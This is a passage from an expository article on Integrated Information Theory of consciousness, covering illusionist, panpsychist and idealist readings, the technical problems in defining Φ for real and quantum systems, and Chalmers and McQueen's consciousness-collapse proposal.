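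Even for an illusionist, much of the explanation is missing. McQueen says we can only speculate about how introspection might detect high Φ. He suggests it could respond to something that accompanies high Φ, such as synchronised activity in distant parts of the brain.

He derives the prediction that the higher the Φ of the state a person introspects, the stronger the illusion. Researchers could test this by comparing Φ with how strongly people feel that consciousness can't be physical. But he recognises that such feelings also depend on what people already believe. For example, a philosopher might give up dualism after reading a book, presumably without any fall in Φ.

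### A case for keeping panpsychism

Mørch thinks panpsychism could be an advantage for IIT. She considers Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell. Physics describes how things behave and relate to each other, but not what they are in themselves. Experience is the one thing we seem to know in itself, so perhaps it is the inner nature of matter. Russellian panpsychists don't have to derive experience from physics, as physicalists do, or find a separate causal role for it, as dualists do.

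Their main difficulty is explaining how the tiny experiences of particles combine into the experience of a person. IIT could help by specifying when this happens. Once the Φ of a whole exceeds that of its parts, the whole becomes conscious and the parts lose their separate consciousness.

Mørch finds, however, that the two theories conflict as they stand, because of what she calls the coarse-graining problem. One can describe a brain as a system of particles changing over nanoseconds or as a system of neurons changing over milliseconds, and the second description gives a higher Φ. According to IIT, experience depends only on the level of detail with the highest Φ, not on anything finer. So replacing a person's neurons with silicon ones that worked in the same way would leave the person's experience unchanged. But silicon and carbon atoms behave differently. If experience is the inner nature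 of matter and determines how matter behaves, a difference in behaviour requires a difference in experience. That difference can't lie in the atoms' experiences, because under exclusion they have none of their own.

She offers two repairs:

- **Apply exclusion separately at each level of detail.** The atoms could then have their own experiences alongside the person's. But a patch of uniform green in someone's visual field might consist of tiny experiences of blue and yellow, and so be both uniform and not uniform.
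- **Let the fine detail affect the quality of experience but not its structure.** The person with silicon neurons would see tomatoes and grass in colours we can't imagine, but the two would contrast as much as red and green do for us. Mørch admits that the link between fine structure and quality would be mysterious.

McQueen cites Mørch's argument as persuasive evidence that IIT is inconsistent with this kind of panpsychism. A physicalist does not face this problem, since most physicalists accept that silicon and carbon brains could have the same experience. But Mørch regards her repairs as small modifications, and if one works, IIT could support a form of panpsychism that does more to address the hard problem than physicalism does.

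### From panpsychism to idealism

Tononi has since moved further from physicalism. In their 2025 overview, he and Boly hold that only conscious entities genuinely exist, while apples and planets exist only for something else. They use "physical" to mean what an observer can establish by observing and manipulating things. They list the "demotion to illusion" of consciousness among the absurd results of treating the physical world as basic. They also say that the many minor systems outside the main one in a brain "would not be conscious in any meaningful way", and call them "ontological dust".

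Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023), in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, examine an earlier statement of this position. They interpret it as a form of idealism, the view that reality is ultimately mental, and describe it as illusionism turned upside down because it treats experience as real and neurons and brain scanners as unreal. They object that supporters of IIT 4.0 also endorse realism, which holds that something exists independently of our own experience. If only experiences exist, it is hard to see what that something could be.

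They reject the reply that realism is just a working assumption for scientists, because it would still be an assumption about what exists. They propose instead that only other experiences, such as yours, exist independently of mine. This removes the contradiction, but a physicalist could hardly accept it.

Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, find a related tension in IIT. Its supporters treat experience as primary but then explain it in terms of physical causes and effects. Early papers described the brain as generating consciousness, which made a reductive reading natural. Signorelli and colleagues suggest that IIT might do better with non-mechanistic explanations, such as mathematical ones. McQueen's approach would instead relieve the tension by giving up the primacy of experience and keeping the physical account.

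This later work, though not a response to McQueen, makes his label out of date, since the orthodox interpretation is now closer to idealism than to panpsychism as he defined it. It also gives some support to his central claim, because Tononi and an illusionist could agree on the Φ of a brain while disagreeing about whether the experience or the brain is real. That would be difficult if the mathematics implied an answer.

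### Reception

There appears to be no published reply devoted to McQueen's 2019 article. Fallon and Blackmon cite it in their introduction as an example of the occasional, brief treatments of IIT's metaphysics. They cite the illusionist paper separately, among works whose approach suggests that IIT's theoretical foundations need to change to save its empirical appeal. Signorelli and colleagues list eight publications by trained philosophers who have developed IIT's concepts, none of them by McQueen.

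Fallon and Blackmon don't discuss his arguments, but their conclusion conflicts with his. They maintain that IIT's metaphysical commitments are "intimately tied to the theory", because its supporters need them to answer objections. For example, when two units are inside a larger group, supporters can avoid saying that the pair differs in consciousness from its exact duplicate by denying that the pair truly exists. Matteo Grasso and Tononi confirmed to Fallon and Blackmon that they would deny the two pairs are duplicates, broadly because the pairs don't have the same intrinsic existence. By similar reasoning, the left hemisphere of a normal brain might not truly exist either.

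The exclusion rule raises the same issue. In IIT 4.0, part of the justification for the rule is the principle that, of several overlapping systems, only the one that exists the most really exists. A defender of the neutral formulation can't rely on that principle and needs another reason to keep the rule.

Mørch supplies one, although she offers it for a different purpose. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, people seem to lose consciousness long before the Φ of their brains reaches zero. Exclusion would explain this if the Φ of the whole brain had fallen below that of some of its parts. This is a physical hypothesis, which a physicalist could accept without any view about what truly exists. But when Mørch wrote, nobody knew whether it was true, because Φ is so hard to measure in a brain.

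## Is Φ well defined for real physical systems, including quantum ones?

Researchers can't yet measure Φ in a brain, and it is unclear whether Φ has a definite value there. McQueen's case against the axiomatic method and panpsychism doesn't depend on this question, which comes mostly from other papers, some of them his own. But the question matters to anyone who connects consciousness with Φ, whatever their philosophy.

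Calculating Φ requires a list of units, the states each unit can be in, and the probability of the system moving from any of its states to any other. McQueen stipulated this description for the dyad, but real objects don't come with one.

In the 2026 version of their paper, McQueen and colleagues describe two photons travelling through two optical cables that cross without touching and feed back into each other. Horizontal polarisation counts as 0 and vertical as 1. If the units are the photons, each one keeps its own polarisation, so the pair is not integrated. If the units are two places, A and B, each takes on the other's previous state at every step. This is the dyad, and its Φ is above zero. So under IIT, whether the device is conscious depends on what one counts as a unit.

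They choose the places because that description gives the higher Φ. This extends IIT 4.0's principle that what exists is what exists the most. A defender of the neutral formulation can't rely on that principle, but could still adopt the working rule of using the description with the highest Φ, given evidence for it.

### Three gaps in the definition

In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano identify three further problems with Φ as IIT 3.0 defines it.

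One is the choice of a distance. IIT 3.0 compares the probabilities for the whole system with those for its separated parts, using the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves, so it requires a distance between states. For on/off units, one can count the units that differ. Suppose instead that units have many levels, and two states differ by three levels in one unit and four in another. The distance is 7 if one adds the differences, 5 if one uses Pythagoras's theorem, and 4 if only the largest difference counts. Barrett and Mediano find no principle in IIT that selects one of these, and there are also alternatives to the earth mover's distance. In simulations, such choices profoundly changed the behaviour of a variant of Φ, even in small systems.

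IIT 4.0 partly fixes this. It uses a new measure, the "intrinsic difference", which depends only on the probabilities and needs no distance between states. According to Albantakis, Prentner and Durham's *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (2023), three requirements that fit IIT's postulates determine this measure uniquely. This answers much of the complaint for anyone who accepts the requirements.

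Another problem is that the calculation starts by treating all past states as equally likely. This makes no sense if the range of states has no limits. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, for instance, has no precise maximum or minimum. One could divide the voltages into a finite number of bands, but there are many ways to do so, and nobody has shown that Φ stays finite as the bands become narrower.

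The most serious problem is that Φ requires the probabilities for the next state to depend only on the present state, and many descriptions of real systems don't meet this condition. Barrett and Mediano use the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at each step. Suppose we record only whether it is above some threshold. If it is just above, it has a one-in-two chance of dropping to the threshold at the next step, but if it is further above, it has no chance. Knowing only that the number is above the threshold therefore doesn't fix the probability that it will stay above, which depends on where the number has been. We also can't assume that every position above the threshold is equally likely, because there are infinitely many.

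Even one description of this kind is a problem, because IIT requires comparing all possible descriptions and choosing the one with the highest Φ. A supporter could argue for comparing only memoryless descriptions, but that might exclude the ones neuroscientists use. Brain activity shows memory at many levels, from the electrical rhythms recorded at the scalp to the currents through single membrane channels.

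A fourth difficulty arises even for toy systems that meet all these conditions. Calculating Φ involves repeated searches for a maximum or minimum, and these can end in ties. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* presents an algorithm that finds every value of Φ that IIT 3.0's definition allows for a system, and shows that there can be more than one. IIT 4.0 breaks such ties in favor of the option that gives the whole system the most Φ.

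### A patch of matter

IIT is supposed to apply to everything, so Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, ask what it would take to apply IIT 4.0 to an arbitrary patch of matter. One would have to divide the patch into components, choose a time step and decide which states of each component to distinguish, then calculate the patch's integration for every combination of these choices and keep the highest result. The exclusion rule would require repeating this for every other patch that overlaps with it.

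Nobody has calculated Φ for any real system, or for a realistic model of one. Researchers have calculated it only for small networks of on/off units that they treat as indivisible, whereas a neuron is made of smaller and smaller parts, down to particles. Barrett and colleagues say that IIT's procedure currently gives no output for a brain, and that there is no point in looking for a practical method until someone solves the memory problem.

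They also object to researchers' claims to have "approximated" Φ from brain data. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path because Einstein's theory gives an exact path to compare it with, and physicists can put a limit on the error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, since no formula connects the two. Existing brain measures are proxies for Φ in this sense. The most successful one measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, and its score reliably falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. This is useful evidence that integration and variety matter, but it can't confirm a particular value of Φ, such as the figure of one billion for the human cerebrum.

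Barrett and colleagues suggest two possible remedies. A new formula could use only the present state of a system. It could also apply to continuous fields, above all the electromagnetic field, since the best theories in fundamental physics describe fields rather than networks of switches. They don't know whether either change would succeed. A defender of the neutral formulation is freer to try them than someone who thinks the axioms dictate the present postulates. But several postulates concern how a system constrains its own past and future, and it is debatable whether a theory without them would still be IIT.

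### How much depends on the version

The dyad avoids all these problems, yet its Φ is still 2 under IIT 2.0, 1 under IIT 3.0 and 4 under IIT 4.0. (In one passage McQueen and colleagues give 2 for IIT 3.0 as well, but this appears to be a slip, since the calculation by Chalmers and McQueen that they cite gives 1.)

The figure of 4 comes from adding up contributions. With the connection intact, A's present state fixes B's next state with probability 1. If noise replaces the connection, the probability is ½. The contribution is

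1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1

The calculation for B's past state gives the same result, and IIT takes the smaller of the two, so A contributes 1, as does B. IIT 4.0 calls these contributions "distinctions". It also counts "relations", which describe how the constraints on past and future are linked. The dyad has two relations, each worth 1, so the total is 4.

The difference matters because the versions also conflict over what is conscious and what it experiences, which a mere change of scale, like that from Celsius to Fahrenheit, wouldn't affect. Chalmers and McQueen, working with IIT 3.0, call the dyad the simplest system with a Φ above zero. In IIT 4.0, the simplest conscious system is a single unit that determines its own next state. On Chalmers and McQueen's reading of IIT 3.0, the dyad has a different experience in each of its four states, while in IIT 4.0 it has the same experience in all four.

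### Quantum versions of Φ

Quantum mechanics adds a problem for very light objects. As Chalmers and McQueen explain, a system's probability of moving from one state to another may depend on both the positions and the momenta of its parts, and no quantum system has precise values for both. The imprecision is negligible for something as heavy as a neuron, but it may leave Φ undefined for electrons. One could define Φ from positions alone, or set it to zero below a certain mass, but either rule would be hard to justify except as a convenience.

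Other researchers have rebuilt the measure in quantum terms. Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018), in *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, make three replacements:

- The units become quantum systems with a fixed number of levels. The simplest is a qubit, which has two.
- Density matrices replace lists of probabilities. These can also represent superposition and entanglement, in which two systems have a joint state that one can't reconstruct from their separate states.
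- Quantum operations replace the rules for moving from one state to the next.

In Zanardi and colleagues' quantum extension of IIT, two qubits that swap states, the quantum counterpart of the dyad, have a Φ of ½. Two entangled qubits that don't interact at all have a Φ of ¾, which is more surprising because units that don't interact have no integration in ordinary IIT. Zanardi and colleagues say that other extensions are possible and that they are not trying to explain consciousness.

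Albantakis and colleagues object that this measure doesn't match ordinary IIT even when the quantum system behaves classically, whereas theirs does. They demonstrate their measure on a standard quantum gate that flips one qubit if the other is 1. The gate has the same causes and effects as its classical counterpart when its inputs are definite. When the input is a suitable superposition, the gate produces an entangled pair, and only the two qubits together have any integrated information.

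This is clear progress, but they define the integrated information of a part of a system (written with a small φ), not the Φ of the whole. Several questions need answers before anyone can use it to identify conscious systems. A qubit entangled with its surroundings has no fully specific state of its own, but IIT requires one. It is also unclear whether a qubit remains the same unit from one step to the next, as a neuron does, and the feedback IIT depends on seems to require this.

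Measurement is harder still to analyze, because IIT depends on what the present state reveals about the past, and infinitely many earlier states could have led to a given measurement result. Albantakis and colleagues know of no method for assigning probabilities to those states. The answer also depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. If collapse is spontaneous and random, the state after a measurement carries almost no information about its causes, but if hidden variables determine the result, it may carry a good deal. On the many-worlds interpretation there is no collapse, but the fundamental description covers all the worlds at once. An analysis at that level would identify only conscious systems that extend across worlds, not individual people within one world.

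IIT is not neutral between interpretations of quantum mechanics. A neutral theory would give the same results whichever interpretation was true. Standard IIT gives no result for a system in superposition, because its formulas cover only systems with definite states. Anyone extending it to superpositions has to deal with the differences between interpretations.

### Letting consciousness cause collapse

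Chalmers and McQueen choose one interpretation of quantum mechanics and use IIT within it. Suppose a particle is in a superposition of two positions and someone measures it. The superposition spreads to the measuring device, then to the person's eyes and brain. On their theory, consciousness resists superposition, so the brain, the device and the particle collapse together to one outcome when the superposition reaches the physical basis of consciousness.

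The simplest version of this idea forbids superpositions of conscious states altogether. But according to the Schrödinger equation, a system can get from one definite state to another only by passing through superpositions of them. Under a strict ban, conscious states could therefore never change, and a sleeping person could not wake up. The underlying phenomenon is called the quantum Zeno effect.

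Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow such superpositions but make them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compares collapse to gambling. If one player has $60 and another has $40, and they bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin, the first will end up with everything 60% of the time. In a superposition, each part's share fluctuates like a player's money until only one part is left, and each part is the one left as often as standard quantum mechanics predicts. In Chalmers and McQueen's version, a superposition collapses to one of the "shapes" that IIT assigns to experiences. If it collapsed to a value of Φ instead, a superposition of two different experiences with the same Φ, which may exist, would never collapse. Superpositions collapse faster when their shapes differ more.

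They present this theory as worth exploring but don't endorse it. Both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation. The theory also has the same problems with Φ, since they simply assume there is some way to get from a physical system to the network IIT needs.

Experiments could in principle test the combination of standard IIT with rapid collapse by consciousness. If a quantum computer held two different shapes in superposition and the usual interference appeared, one or the other theory would be false. Chalmers and McQueen expect such results to rule out the simplest version of the combination. Physicists have already built a gate that can be in a superposition of swapping and not swapping two qubits, but it seems to lack the feedback that would give it a Φ above zero.

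### The dyad in superposition

McQueen and colleagues design a circuit that would supply the feedback, and use it to examine the theory's central requirement, that collapse should be faster when experiences differ more. They start the dyad with A at 0 and B in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. After one swap, the superposition has moved to A, and the dyad is in the state

(|00⟩ + |10⟩) / √2

where |10⟩ means that A is on and B is off. Both parts have the same Φ, but their shapes differ. A's state fixes what B was and will be, so changing A changes A's contribution to the shape and leaves B's as it was. On a simple measure, two states are 2 apart if one unit differs (00 and 10) and 4 apart if both do (00 and 11, or 01 and 10).

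The speed of collapse depends on collapse operators. A single operator assigns a number to each of the four states, and a superposition of two states decays at a rate proportional to the square of the gap between their numbers. The gap must then be the same for all pairs of equally different experiences, and larger for pairs that differ more.

No choice of four numbers achieves this. Suppose 00 has the lowest number. The states 01 and 10 differ from 00 by the same amount, so their numbers must be the same distance above it and therefore equal. With no gap between them, their superposition never collapses, even though their experiences are among the most different the dyad can have. The same contradiction follows whichever state has the lowest number.

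Numbers can be assigned to states so that superpositions of very different experiences always collapse quickly, but then superpositions of some similar experiences do too. For example, if 00, 01, 10 and 11 are assigned 2, 0, 4 and 6, the superposition of 01 and 11 decays nine times as fast as that of 00 and 01, even though the experiences in each pair are the same distance apart, 2.

More operators remove the contradiction, because each state then has several numbers, like coordinates on a map. McQueen and colleagues say that the dyad's four shapes form a tetrahedron, which would take three operators. But the shapes they list lie at the corners of a square, so two are enough, one for each unit. This solution is tailored to the dyad, however. A general theory needs an operator for every number in the shape. For n units with d states each, that makes

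(2ⁿ − 1) × (2dⁿ + 1)

The first factor counts the groups of units. The second counts the numbers for each group: two sets of probabilities and one value of φ. Multiplying them gives 27 operators for the dyad and 385 for three units with three states each. A quantum version of the dyad needs 99.

This undermines the idea that Chalmers and McQueen's theory is simple, but it doesn't refute the theory, whose equations already contain 96 operators for a system of two qubits. Pearle's original theory depends only on the current distribution of mass. A theory based on IIT also depends on what the system would do in states it isn't in, because IIT uses this to define an experience.

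The difficulty remains in IIT 4.0, although the dyad no longer illustrates it. The dyad now has the same experience in all four states, so the circuit would not produce a superposition of experiences, and interference in it would not count against the theory. Larger systems can still have different experiences in different states, and these experiences include relations as well as distinctions. One three-unit system has 60 relations, and one five-unit system has more than 13,000. McQueen and colleagues conclude that a collapse theory would need at least a corresponding number of operators. They argue for this less rigorously than for the single-operator result, and fewer operators might be enough if some relations depend on others.

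They expect the complexity to make testing difficult. Ordinary contact with the environment also destroys interference, so experimenters would need to show that the loss varied with the differences between experiences. For a system complex enough to show the effect, calculating those differences may be beyond any computer.
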